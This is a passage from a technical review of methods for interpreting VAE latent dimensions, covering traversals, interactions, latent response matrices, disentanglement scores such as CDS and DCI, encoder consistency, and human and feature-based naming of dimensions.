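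Few studies of VAE codes calculate these indices. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) applies both kinds to networks given images with several alterations at once, and the same approach would work for a decoder. Single-dimension traversals remain common in recent VAE work. For example, *Exploring coupled tropical Pacific variability within a Multi-branch β-Variational Autoencoder* (2026) compares models with 5 to 30 latent dimensions, partly by how much the dimensions differ in their effect on the reconstructed climate maps. It measures each effect by traversing that dimension independently, so it would miss the joint effect of two climate patterns that strengthen each other.

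### One property in several dimensions

Properties that wrap around, such as direction or hue, need at least two dimensions for similar values to have similar codes. On a single axis, 1° and 359° would be at opposite ends.

An encoder could store an angle θ as the point (√2 cos θ, √2 sin θ). These points form a circle of radius 1.41, which gives each coordinate a variance of 1. Suppose the decoder turns an object to the point's angle, measured from the centre of the circle. The table shows the effect of adding 1 to the first coordinate.

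| Angle before | Code before | Code after | Angle after | Distance from centre after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1.41, 0) | (2.41, 0) | 0° | 2.41 |
| 45° | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 27° | 2.24 |
| 90° | (0, 1.41) | (1, 1.41) | 55° | 1.73 |
| 180° | (−1.41, 0) | (−0.41, 0) | 180° | 0.41 |
| 270° | (0, −1.41) | (1, −1.41) | 305° | 1.73 |

The same step turns the object one way, the other way or not at all, depending on its current angle. The turns cancel out when averaged over all angles. Every step in the table also moves the code off the circle. A real decoder receives only codes on or near the circle during training, so it might not produce a clean rotation at these points.

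The two coordinates have a correlation of zero, even though knowing one narrows the other down to two values. A correlation matrix therefore wouldn't show that they depend on each other. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimating Autoencoder (IDEA) Using CancelOut Layer and a Projected Loss* (2025) reports a related problem in an ordinary autoencoder trained on artificial data. The coefficients used to generate the data were uncorrelated, and a penalty made the codes uncorrelated too, but the codes still mixed the coefficients. One code had almost no correlation with any coefficient, yet leaving it out made reconstruction much worse.

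Leeb and colleagues trained a β-VAE with 24 latent dimensions on 3DShapes and found floor hue spread over two of them. They varied dimensions 16 and 22 together over a grid and held the rest fixed. The grid contained ten separate clusters of codes, each for a different floor hue. Varying dimension 16 alone would follow one straight line through this grid, so the hues that appear would depend on the fixed value of dimension 22.

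Vemishetty and Arora (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models*, saw something similar in VAEs trained on pictures of squares, circles and triangles. They sorted traversals by whether they visibly changed no factors, one factor or several, and reported that dimensions in the last group formed sub-groups that each encoded one factor. Each traversal moved only one dimension, so the results suggest such sub-groups but don't test them by moving their dimensions together.

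In *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, Kalinin (2026) describes how a VAE with too few dimensions, rather than too many, may drop some factors, mix them or fold them into the space that others occupy. Kalinin also notes that variation in rotation can produce rings, or cuts where the encoder separates neighbouring angles.

### Dimensions and factors that depend on one another

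Suppose z₁ and z₂ each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset, with a correlation of 0.9. Moving z₁ to 2 and leaving z₂ at its mean gives the code (2, 0). Neither value is unusual by itself, but the combination is. With the correlation taken into account, its distance from the mean is

2 / √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 4.6 standard deviations.

If the codes are normally distributed, about one in 37,000 lies at least that far out. Without the correlation, the distance would be 2, and about one in seven would lie at least that far out. The perturbation therefore gives the decoder a kind of code that it has probably never received.

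VAE training discourages such correlations, since this one adds about 0.83 nats to the total correlation, but it doesn't always remove them. Kalinin shows that when the encoder's noise is independent between dimensions, each dimension of an ideally trained model has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but these conditions don't force the correlations to be zero.

If factors in the data are correlated, the model can also avoid correlated codes by learning dimensions that combine those factors. Suppose size and brightness each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and they affect the output equally strongly in orthogonal directions. As in the example of the two lamps, a VAE would learn one dimension for their sum and another for their difference. A step of 1 in the first dimension raises both by 0.97 standard deviations, while a step of 1 in the second raises size by 0.22 standard deviations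 and lowers brightness by the same amount.

Perturbing either dimension now stays close to the data, but each perturbation changes both size and brightness. To raise size by two standard deviations without changing brightness, the experimenter would have to shift the two dimensions by about 1.0 and 4.5. The resulting code is again 4.6 standard deviations from the mean, because large, dim objects are rare in the data whichever axes are used.

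Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, proved a general version of this result. If the prior's dimensions are independent and the true factors are not, any model that matches the data distribution exactly must be entangled. They then trained 2,880 models without labels, using six VAE objectives, on data in which a chosen pair of factors was correlated. A smaller σ, the spread around a straight line relating the two factors, means a stronger correlation. The table gives the models' average entanglement score for the chosen pair, where a higher score means the two factors are harder to separate in the code.

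| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Typical score for other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DShapes, object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.09 |
| dSprites, rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D, two movements of the robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 to 0.16 |

The correlated pair's scores were substantially higher on 3DShapes, but on the other two datasets the strongest correlation raised the score by only 0.04 to 0.06. Träuble and colleagues nevertheless call the scores substantially higher on all three.

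The traversals on 3DShapes match the size and brightness example. When object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated, one dimension typically changed both along the line that related them, and another changed both at right angles to that line. Even the model with the best DCI score of the 180 trained on the most strongly correlated version showed this pattern. A model can therefore have a high overall score even when two of its dimensions are badly mixed.

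Träuble and colleagues also gave this model images that combined a large object with a viewing angle it never had in training. The model reconstructed them, and their codes extended the pattern formed by the training codes. So a code far outside the training data can still decode to a sensible image. But this result comes from one model of simple rendered scenes, and it may not hold for photographs.

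Later methods try to avoid the problem by no longer rewarding independence. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) requires only that every combination of latent values be possible, however rare. It reports relative improvements of over 60% on common benchmarks with correlated factors. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) instead rewards codes whose parts can be recombined into valid images. When one, two or three pairs of factors in 3DShapes were correlated, its average DCI fell from 0.84 to about 0.80. That drop could easily be chance, because each setting had three seeds, with a standard deviation of up to 0.1 between them.

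There is less evidence from real photographs. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, report that none of four objectives with modified penalties achieved a higher DCI than a standard VAE on CelebA. They attribute this to correlations between the labelled attributes of the faces. But CelebA differs from the synthetic datasets in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of correlation.

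### Perturbing pairs and groups

The direct test for an interaction moves two dimensions separately and then together:

Iᵢⱼ = D(z + δeᵢ + δeⱼ) − D(z + δeᵢ) − D(z + δeⱼ) + D(z).

If the two effects add up, Iᵢⱼ is zero. For Y = z₁z₂, I₁₂ equals δ² from any base code, including the zero vector. The drawback is that there are many combinations to test. Ten dimensions have 45 pairs, and thirty have 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

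A first check that needs fewer decodes uses two codes, A and B. It changes coordinate j from A's value to B's twice, first with the other coordinates held at A's values and then with them held at B's, and measures how the output changes each time. If dimension j doesn't interact with the others, the two output changes are identical. Checking all d dimensions this way takes 2d + 2 decodes for each pair of codes. A difference shows that dimension j interacts with at least one other dimension, but doesn't identify which.

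An experimenter who already knows which dimensions belong together can perturb them as a group. Saltelli and colleagues say that a good sensitivity method should allow this. *From Heat Stress to Perception* (2026) gives the Sobol index for a group, which replaces the single input in the first-order formula with a set of inputs. For Y = z₁z₂, the pair has an index of 1. Leeb and colleagues' response matrix can suggest which dimensions to group. It records how much changing one dimension alters each dimension of the re-encoded image.

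Another option is to build the groups into training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement*, give the example of coloured points scattered in the shape of a butterfly. The horizontal and vertical positions depend on each other, but position as a whole is independent of colour. Their model replaces the total correlation penalty with

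KL(q(z) ‖ Πg q(zg)),

where zg is the part of the code that belongs to group g. The penalty discourages dependence between groups and permits it within them. With one group it disappears, leaving an ordinary VAE, and with one dimension per group it becomes the total correlation. On artificial data built from three independent pairs of variables, their model separated the pairs better than the four alternatives they tested.

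Li and colleagues also show why checking dimensions two at a time isn't enough. Suppose three binary variables take the values (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) equally often. Any two of them are independent, but any two together determine the third. The grouped model avoids this problem by comparing whole groups, but the experimenter has to choose the number of groups and their maximum size before training. Perturbing this model can reveal what a group encodes, but the individual dimensions within the group may have no separate meaning.

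### Moving the other dimensions as well

Perturbations can stay closer to the data if the other dimensions move too. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the experimenter could set z₁ to 2 and draw z₂ from its distribution given that value, which has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44.

Drawing the other dimensions conditionally on z₁ changes the question from what the decoder does with z₁ to what images with z₁ = 2 tend to look like. Suppose the decoder ignores z₁ and outputs Y = z₂. Under conditional draws, moving z₁ still changes the average output, and the first-order formula gives z₁ an index of 0.81. Its total index, calculated as the share of variance that remains when every other dimension is known, is 0. A first-order index can never exceed the total when inputs are independent, so this result is a sign that the usual interpretation no longer applies.

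Conditional draws also require a model of how the codes are distributed. A covariance matrix is enough for normally distributed codes, but it would fail on the circle, where the correlation is zero.

Labels offer a way to change one factor by moving several dimensions together. Träuble and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict object size and viewing angle from the two entangled dimensions. For the strongest correlation, the entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 with 100 labelled images, and only to 0.15 with 10,000. Inverting the regression would show how far to move each dimension to change size alone, though the resulting code could still be far from the data. The linear version fails if other dimensions also encode the pair, or if a factor has no natural order, as with colour categories.

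They also trained β-VAEs on pairs of images that differed in a single factor. These models often reached a perfect DCI score even when the factors were strongly correlated, so each dimension could be tested separately. Suitable pairs might come from neighbouring video frames, but they are hard to obtain for a factor like a person's age.

If the codes lie on a curved surface, the experimenter can move along that surface. For the angle example, that means moving around the circle instead of along one coordinate. Leeb and colleagues used re-encoded images to estimate where the data lie in latent space, then searched for paths that stayed there. In their model of 3DShapes, a straight path between two codes in dimensions 13 and 14 produced blurry, unrealistic shadows halfway along, but the curved path didn't. Their method estimates the surface on a grid, which becomes impractical for more than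 a few dimensions at once. A curved path also changes several coordinates, so its effect can't be attributed to any one of them.

Some data have no continuous path between classes. In Kalinin's simplified model, two classes each consist of a single image and occur equally often. The best decoder blends the two images wherever their codes overlap. Lowering β narrows this region but never removes it, so any path from one class to the other passes through images that belong to neither.

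## Checking a perturbation by encoding its output again

A decoder produces an output for any code, including combinations of values that the encoder never assigns to a real input. One way to check a perturbation is to pass the decoded image back through the encoder. If shifting dimension 5 changed something the model represents, the new code should differ from the old one in dimension 5. If nothing differs, or the difference appears in dimension 8 instead, the perturbation's effect needs another explanation.

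### The latent response

Leeb and colleagues call the code that comes back the latent response. Write h(z) for the posterior means obtained by decoding z and encoding the result. Their test of dimension j goes like this:

1. Draw a base code z at random.
2. Decode it and encode the output, which gives h(z).
3. Replace zⱼ with a new random value, keep the other coordinates, and call the result z̃.
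4. Decode and encode again, which gives h(z̃).
5. Subtract h(z) from h(z̃) in every dimension.
6. Repeat with many codes and average the squared differences.

The results fill a response matrix, in which row j and column k hold the effect on dimension k of changing dimension j:

Mⱼₖ = √( ½ · average of (hₖ(z̃) − hₖ(z))² ).

The factor of ½ makes a diagonal entry Mⱼⱼ equal to 1 when the encoder fully recovers the change, because two independent draws from a standard normal distribution have an average squared difference of 2. The entry is 0 if the change has no effect that the encoder can detect. An off-diagonal entry above 0 means that dimension k also moved, although the experimenter changed only dimension j.

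Step 5 subtracts h(z) instead of z because the round trip alters codes even without a perturbation. In the three-dimension example, the code (1, 1, 1) comes back as (0.99, 0.80, 0). Subtracting the original code would suggest that dimension 3 had changed, when in fact the decoder doesn't use it.

The formula draws base codes from the prior, which can cover regions where the encoder places no real inputs. *CoVAE* (2025) attributes most of the poor quality of VAE samples to this "prior hole" problem. The first version of Leeb and colleagues' work, *Interventional Assays for the Latent Space of Autoencoders* (Leeb, 2021), used latent responses mainly to look for such holes. Base codes taken from real images are safer for interpreting dimensions, because responses inside a hole reveal little about the data.

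### What the diagonal measures

*The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) derives an exact solution for the linear case with an ideal encoder. When the columns are orthogonal and the observation noise is 1, a round trip multiplies coordinate j by ℓⱼ² / (1 + ℓⱼ²), which equals 1 − σⱼ². For standard normal codes, this factor is the diagonal entry of the response matrix.

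| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output change, step of one prior deviation | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Output change, step of one posterior deviation | 0.995 | 0.894 | 0 |
| Diagonal entry of the response matrix | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0 |

All three measures rank the dimensions in the same order, but the ratio between the first two dimensions is 5 for prior-sized steps, 1.1 for posterior-sized steps and 1.2 for the response. The response is close to the posterior-sized result because it is the square of that result. It also levels off, so lengthening the first column from 10 to 100 would make the output change ten times as large but raise the response only from 0.990 to 0.9999. A diagonal entry therefore shows how reliably the encoder detects a change, but it is a poor guide to how large the change looks.

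In this example the diagonal also equals the variance of the posterior means, which can be computed without decoding. Decoding and re-encoding is worth the extra computation only if the encoder and decoder are inconsistent, or if other dimensions respond. Comparing Mⱼⱼ with 1 − σⱼ² is a rough test for inconsistency. An Mⱼⱼ far below that value suggests that the encoder misses changes it should be precise enough to detect.

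The diagonal separates active dimensions from passive ones well. In the 24-dimension model of 3DShapes that Leeb and colleagues trained with β = 4, eleven diagonal entries lie between 0.7 and 1.0, and the other thirteen round to 0.0, so almost any threshold would give the same split. Entries can also exceed 1. One reached 1.6 in a model of MPI3D, which means that the re-encoded codes differed more than a pair of draws from the prior usually would.

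Leeb and colleagues describe the round trip as a filter that keeps meaningful information and removes noise. They reason that the decoder learns to produce the same image from every noisy code for an input, so small shifts should not change its output. This holds for passive dimensions, but in the linear example 99% of any shift in dimension 1 survives the round trip, even if the shift is well within the encoder's noise. Stronger filtering needs a nonlinear model, such as one whose codes form separate clusters.

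### Responses in other dimensions

An off-diagonal response can appear when a perturbation moves the code away from the data. In the earlier example of an angle stored on a circle, adding 1 to the first coordinate of (0, 1.41) gives (1, 1.41), which is off the circle. If the encoder always returns a point on the circle, the code comes back as about (0.82, 1.15), so the second coordinate has changed too. Leeb and colleagues suggest treating two dimensions as one variable if perturbing each one produces a similar response in the other.

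Their 3DShapes model supports this only weakly. Its two floor-hue dimensions affect each other with a strength of 0.2, as do its two wall-hue dimensions. But the entries for the two object-hue dimensions are just 0.1, no larger than many entries for unrelated dimensions. The matrix can be used to find candidate pairs to plot together, but a reader could easily miss one.

Leeb and colleagues also read the matrix as a causal graph. Changing dimension 20, which controls object size, produces a response in dimension 4, which is related to shape, but changing dimension 4 produces no response in dimension 20, so they conclude that dimension 20 is a "parent" of dimension 4. However, the decoder received the same value of dimension 4 before and after dimension 20 was changed. The response arose when the encoder processed the new image, so it might mean only that the encoder partly confuses size with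 shape. The response is also small, at 0.2, compared with 0.1 when the floor hue is changed.

The response matrix can have small off-diagonal entries even when the dimensions are entangled. Rotating the first two dimensions of the three-dimension example by 45 degrees mixes both factors into both dimensions, but the matrix barely changes. Its first two diagonal entries become 0.90, and the off-diagonal entries linking them become 0.10. If the observation noise were close to zero, the encoder could recover every change almost perfectly with or without the rotation, and the matrix would look the same. Leeb and colleagues acknowledge that their tools rely on some alignment between the axes and the information in the code, which the matrix can't test.

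### Conditioning on known factors

If the true factors are known, the experimenter can restrict the perturbations to changes that a single factor causes. To test floor hue, they take a set of images identical except for floor hue, encode them, and use only values of zⱼ that occur in this set. A dimension that encodes object size has nearly the same value for all these images, so replacing one value with another changes almost nothing. A dimension that encodes floor hue varies widely, and the encoder should recover the change. Repeating this for every factor and dimension gives a conditioned response matrix, with entries M\*_cj for factor c and dimension j.

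Both the old and the new value of zⱼ have to come from the matched images. The printed formula draws the old value from the prior, which would produce a response even in a dimension unrelated to the factor. The zeros in the published matrices suggest that the experiments took both values from the matched images.

The causal disentanglement score (CDS) reduces this matrix to one number:

CDS = Σⱼ (largest M\*_cj over the factors c) / Σ_cj M\*_cj,

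which Leeb and colleagues then rescale so that it runs from 0 to 1. It is 1 if each active dimension responds to only one factor. Nothing in the formula requires every factor to have a dimension, so a model that encodes a single factor and loses the rest can get a perfect score.

Unlike the plain response matrix, CDS detects the rotation. For noise-free images, the original three-dimension example scores 1 and the rotated version about 0.1. But CDS doesn't describe what the rotated dimensions do to the output. Each has 96% of its squared effect on the first factor, while its conditioned responses to the two factors are fairly similar, at about 0.63 and 0.51. The method checks whether the changes in zⱼ that accompany a change in a factor remain after decoding and encoding again, without measuring whether that factor changed in the decoded image.

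### Why CDS and DCI can disagree

Leeb and colleagues argue for CDS on the grounds that DCI, the earlier score based on predicting factors from codes, uses only the encoder. Clapham and colleagues found that classifiers can get some information from a passive dimension. DCI may therefore credit a passive dimension with a factor it doesn't control, even though that dimension's conditioned response is zero.

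Correlated factors cause a different problem. In the earlier case where large objects tend to be bright, DCI would count the brightness dimension as encoding size. The conditioned matrix avoids this error by using images in which size varies and brightness doesn't. The choice of images prevents the error, so a score based on the encoder alone would avoid it too if the experimenter calculated it on the same images. This doesn't work when nobody can produce or find such images, as with most photographs.

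The table gives CDS first and DCI second for each model. The MPI3D models had 12 latent dimensions.

| β | 3DShapes, 12 dimensions | 3DShapes, 24 dimensions | MPI3D Toy (rendered) | MPI3D Real (photographed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44, 0.30 | 0.52, 0.49 | 0.69, 0.33 | 0.61, 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.86, 0.17 | 0.69, 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.58, 0.46 | 0.72, 0.67 | 0.66, 0.11 | 0.40, 0.09 |
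| 8 | 0.71, 0.66 | 0.78, 0.73 | 1.00, 0.13 | 0.70, 0.08 |

On 3DShapes, both scores rise with β, and their correlation across the eight models is 0.97. The DCI score is 0.03 to 0.14 lower than the other. Leeb and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations between dimensions and factors make DCI "undeservedly low", and that this could unfairly penalise larger codes. But the gap between the two scores was smaller for models with 24 dimensions than for those with 12, except at β = 8, where it was the same.

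Part of the gap may come from the formulas. CDS uses the largest share of a dimension's response, while DCI as originally defined uses the entropy of the shares. A dimension with half its weight on one of six factors and a tenth on each of the others scores 0.40 with the CDS formula and 0.16 with the original DCI formula. Leeb and colleagues write in their appendix that they calculate both scores in the same way, but the published definitions differ.

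The paper's main example of a disagreement is also small. In the 3DShapes model with 24 dimensions, DCI's importance matrix gives dimension 4 an importance of 0.1 for object size, which the paper attributes to a correlation. Its conditioned response is 0.0. Dimension 20 has an importance of 0.9 and a conditioned response of 1.0, so anyone reading either matrix would conclude that dimension 20 encodes size.

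On MPI3D, the CDS and DCI scores are almost uncorrelated across the eight models (about 0.05). The predictors behind DCI gave importances of around 0.1 to many dimensions whose response was zero, presumably because they were fitting noise. One advantage of CDS here is that it leaves those dimensions out.

But a higher CDS doesn't necessarily mean a better code. The β = 8 model of MPI3D Toy scored a perfect 1.00 even though it had only one active dimension for seven factors. In its conditioned matrix, that dimension responds to camera height at 1.2, background colour at 0.5 and three other factors at 0.1 or 0.2. Putting those values into the formula gives a score of about 0.5, so the published score may be an error or come from a different training run. The table doesn't report variation between runs, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret.

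Leeb and colleagues report CDS only on these datasets. They also plotted responses for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, but they describe their experiments as focused on synthetic data. The plain response matrix needs no labels, so applying it to photographs is straightforward, although checking its results would be much harder there.

### When the encoder misreads the decoder's output

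The method assumes that the encoder can recover the latent code from an image the decoder generates, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016) points out that VAEs don't always reconstruct their inputs, because a powerful enough decoder tends to leave the code unused. If the decoder ignored the code, every diagonal entry would be close to zero.

Cemgil and colleagues identified a separate problem, which can affect models that do use their codes. The training objective constrains the encoder only on the training images, so even a model that minimises it perfectly can encode other images arbitrarily, including those its own decoder produces. They illustrated this by repeatedly encoding and decoding a coloured digit, which gradually changed into something else.

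Codes can drift even when the encoder isn't faulty. In the three-dimension example, the encoder is exact, but each round trip through the posterior means multiplies dimension 2 by 0.8, so only 11% of its original value remains after ten trips. An encoder is inconsistent if its codes move farther than its own uncertainty can explain, or in directions that its uncertainty can't explain.

To correct the problem, Cemgil and colleagues added a penalty for the distance between a code and the code obtained by decoding it and encoding the output. They judged the result mainly by robustness. They used a classifier trained on the codes of coloured digits and searched for image changes of at most 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, that would alter the predicted digit.

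| Training | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, changes up to 0.1 | Accuracy, changes up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | 93.8% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| With the consistency penalty | 97.3% | 88.1% | 54.8% |
| Standard VAE, encoder retrained afterwards | 94.1% | 72.8% | 20.8% |

The first row gives a reason for caution when using latent responses. If tiny pixel changes can move a code far enough to alter the predicted digit, a faint artefact in a decoded image might also produce a large response. However, Cemgil and colleagues searched for the most damaging changes, and a decoder's artefacts are unlikely to be as harmful. The penalty was less effective on faces. With changes of up to 0.1, accuracy was 68.9% for detecting glasses but only 3.6% for detecting smiles.

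The method in the last row is the most useful for perturbation studies. It keeps the decoder fixed and retrains the encoder on the decoder's own samples, without any training data. An experimenter could run the response test with both the original and the retrained encoder. If a response changes greatly, the original result probably depended on the original encoder's errors in encoding generated images.

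*DOT-VAE* (2022) uses the check as a training signal. During training, it changes individual latent codes, generates an image and encodes that image again to recover the changed code, which encourages each code to have a distinct effect. High diagonal responses are expected from a model trained this way, so they are weaker evidence than they would be for an ordinary VAE. They show that training succeeded, but a person might still be unable to name what any dimension controls.

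The response matrix can also miss decoder faults that affect parts of the output the encoder ignores. Suppose the decoder in the three-dimension example had a fault that set the third output number to 50 whenever z₁ exceeded 2. The encoder gives that number no weight, so the response matrix would not change, though anyone looking at the output would see the fault immediately. Conversely, a decoder might express a dimension as a pattern too faint for people to see but clear enough for the encoder to detect. The response would then be near 1 for a traversal that looks constant. Measures of output change, such as the CES of Roy and colleagues, would expose the first case, so it makes sense to report them alongside the response.

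### Using the round trip to find where the data lie

The distance between z and h(z) seems to be a simple test of whether a perturbation has gone too far. Leeb and colleagues treated it as an approximate distance from z to the part of latent space that the data occupy, and used it to find the curved paths in the previous section.

A code can move very little when it is decoded and encoded again, even if it is not close to the data. In a test on points from a double helix, codes moved very little both where the data lay and along the boundaries between regions, where neighbouring codes move apart. Leeb and colleagues therefore look at both how far codes move and whether they converge.

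In linear models, the distance a code moves can also be a poor guide to how far it is from the data. In the three-dimension example, the code (30, 0, 0) is far outside the data but comes back as (29.7, 0, 0), a movement of 0.3. The code (0, 0, 3) moves by 3, although it differs from an ordinary code only in a dimension that the decoder ignores. Real networks rarely extrapolate this neatly. Looking at the decoded image is no more reliable, because codes well outside the data can decode to recognisable images, as Träuble and colleagues and later Leeb and colleagues found.

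In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) study what happens when a model repeatedly decodes a code and encodes the result. If each round trip, from z to h(z), brings nearby codes closer together, the codes eventually settle at fixed points, or attractors. The researchers argue that if this condition holds and the model approximates the data well, the movement h(z) − z is locally proportional to the gradient of the log density of codes, so it points towards more typical codes.

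In the three-dimension example this is only partly true. The gradient in dimension j is −zⱼ, and the movement is −σⱼ²zⱼ. The two have the same sign in every dimension, but for the same gradient the movement is about 100 times smaller in dimension 1 than in dimension 3. Two equally unlikely codes can therefore move by very different amounts, because the movement depends heavily on how precise each dimension is.

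Repeating the round trip is also a risky way to clean up a perturbed code. Fumero and colleagues trained 30 autoencoders on three image datasets, with codes of 2 to 512 dimensions. In the models with 16 dimensions or fewer, the attractors tended to resemble individual training images. Many round trips could therefore replace the perturbed image with a stored example and erase the effect the experimenter wanted to measure, a risk that a single trip mostly avoids.

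The shape of the data can cause local failures even if the model is accurate elsewhere. *Autoencoding Dynamics* (2025) examines an autoencoder that stores positions on a circle in a single dimension, so the encoder has to cut the circle somewhere. The decoded points looked right, staying within 1% of the circle's radius. But a simple motion around the circle, carried over into the latent space, went the wrong way near the cut, at a point where it should have stopped. Averaging the response over all base codes would mostly hide such a fault, because it affects so few of them. Plotting the response against the starting value of zⱼ would show it as a sudden jump.

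## Naming a dimension and testing the name

Perturbing a dimension produces a difference image, a CES value or a latent response, but not a name such as "head angle". A person can name the dimension by looking at decoded images and describing what changes, or software can measure chosen features of the output and tabulate them against the dimensions. Both methods can produce a name for almost any dimension, even one with no single meaning, so the name needs to be tested separately.

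### Names from people

Most names for dimensions in the VAE literature come from an experimenter looking at a traversal. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested whether people who look at traversals can tell an entangled model from a disentangled one. They used dSprites and Sinelines, artificial curves that each combine a straight line with a sine wave. For each dataset, they compared an ordinary autoencoder, a standard VAE and a "ground-truth" model whose five dimensions were the true factors.

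Ross and colleagues recruited 90 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 15 for each combination of dataset and task, and each person worked with all three models. In the single-dimension task, participants saw an output and had to say whether a hidden dimension was low, medium or high, with either traversals or groups of example images as a guide. In the interactive reconstruction task, a different group saw an output and a target, and adjusted sliders, one per dimension, until the two matched by at least 90%. They could skip a question after trying for 30 seconds.

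| | Autoencoder | VAE | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, reconstructions completed | 15% | 51% | 75% |
| Sinelines, reconstructions completed | 34% | 63% | 83% |
| dSprites, DCI | 0.14 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Sinelines, DCI | 0.21 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Interactive reconstruction clearly separated the autoencoder from the ground-truth model on both datasets. The VAE fell between them, but its differences from the other two were only marginally significant. The single-dimension task showed no significant differences between the models after correction for the number of statistical tests. On Sinelines with example images, people even answered correctly more often for the autoencoder (81%) than for the ground-truth model (65%).

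Interviews with three other participants suggest why. They matched pictures by eye without working out what the dimension did. Some true factors are also hard to see in a static display. A shape rotated by nearly 0° looks the same as one rotated by nearly 360°, so people could barely tell "low" rotation from "high". They were almost always right about vertical position but struggled with horizontal position in the traversals, probably because the shape moved in the same direction as the row of images.

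The comparison doesn't prove that traversals were at fault, because Ross and colleagues deliberately gave the single-dimension task other weaknesses, such as feedback only after each answer. Participants could also complete a reconstruction without understanding any dimension, by moving one slider at a time and watching the agreement score. Participants described doing this with the autoencoder, though they found it slow.

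A further 105 people reconstructed handwritten digits, 15 per model. Among the models with five dimensions, they completed 38% of reconstructions with the autoencoder, 40% with the standard VAE, 62% with a β-TC-VAE and 73% with a β-TC-VAE that had learned from digit labels. The gap between the best and worst models may be larger than this, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who solved no questions, and those people were more common with the hardest models.

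Ten students also labeled the digit models' dimensions. Different students labeled one dimension of the β-TC-VAE "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0". Most labels for one dimension of the label-trained model referred to rotation or skew. Even the autoencoder's dimensions got a few labels, including "rotate" and "thickness". A label from one person is therefore weak evidence, much weaker than similar labels from people who haven't seen each other's answers.

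This is an early result, and later user studies have mostly tested interfaces. They used generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators that usually have no encoder. *GANSlider* (2022) kept one face generator fixed and compared slider designs. In *GANravel* (2023), people separated mixed directions themselves and rated how well they had succeeded. *LatentGandr* (2026) tested reconstruction again, but its two conditions differed in both the interface and the method of finding directions, so it can't isolate the effect of either. None of these studies repeats the comparison between entangled and disentangled VAEs.

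### Names from a table of features

Software can do part of the naming if the output consists of features that already have names, such as the columns of a table. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (Lang, Rahman and Liu, 2026) proposes a procedure for this and a new model, bfVAE. The model combines FactorVAE's total correlation penalty with a target for the overall KL penalty, which controls how much information the code carries.

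Their naming procedure works as follows:

1. Encode an input and move one dimension through 500 or 1,000 evenly spaced values. Hold the others at values drawn from that input's posterior.
2. Decode every code and calculate the variance of each output feature along the traversal.
3. Average these variances over many inputs. This gives a table with a row for each dimension and a column for each feature.
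4. Repeat with retrained models, match their dimensions, and average the tables.

For a linear decoder, each entry is the squared Jacobian entry multiplied by the variance of the steps, so the choice of range matters here too. Lang and colleagues used the posterior mean ± 5 for tables of real data. In the three-dimension example, this range makes dimension 1's entry 25 times as large as dimension 2's. For artificial data they used ± 15 posterior standard deviations, which would reduce the ratio to about 1.2 but would also move dimension 2 about 6.7 to either side of its mean, well outside the data.

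Step 4 is necessary because retraining can change the order of the dimensions. The procedure splits each run's dimensions into informative and uninformative groups by KL penalty. It uses the run with the most informative dimensions as a reference and matches rows from the other runs to it, starting with the highest correlation. Matching stops when no remaining correlation exceeds a threshold, which was 0.5 for the tables and 0.3 for handwritten digits.

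The procedure then pairs the leftover dimensions at random before averaging. If a dimension appears in only one run, its row in the final table is averaged with unrelated rows. Matching similar rows also makes the averaged table look consistent, so the table should show how many runs contributed a real match to each row.

Lang and colleagues did ten runs on each of two tables of real data before naming the dimensions. One table describes white wines and the other describes teams' performances at the 2018 football World Cup.

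| Dimension | Features that changed most | Name or interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Wine 1 | fixed acidity, citric acid, pH | acidity |
| Wine 2 | chlorides | chlorides |
| Wine 3 | volatile acidity | volatile acidity |
| Wine 4 | density, alcohol, residual sugar, total sulphur dioxide | flavour |
| Football 1 | distance covered, goals, shots off target | match intensity and attacking activity |
| Football 2 | goals; more weakly, shots on target, offsides, saves, free kicks | scoring |
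| Football 3 | fouls, red cards, free kicks, possession | game control |
| Football 4 | shots on target, possession, attempts, corners, passing | attacking build-up |

The strongest support for the procedure comes from two artificial datasets with four and six known factors. The bfVAE tables closely matched the true links between factors and features, and the model found the right number of factors. The wine and football names have no comparable support, though they make sense. Almost any group of football statistics would suggest some aspect of the game, and the football model had only 102 training rows.

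The football rows also overlap heavily. Lang and colleagues score each table from 0 to 1, with higher scores when different dimensions affect different features, when the effects are spread evenly across the dimensions, and when the dimensions together affect most of the features. The tables for the artificial datasets scored 0.89 and 0.91, while the football table scored 0.13. At least one run on each real dataset had five informative dimensions, but the averaged tables show only four.

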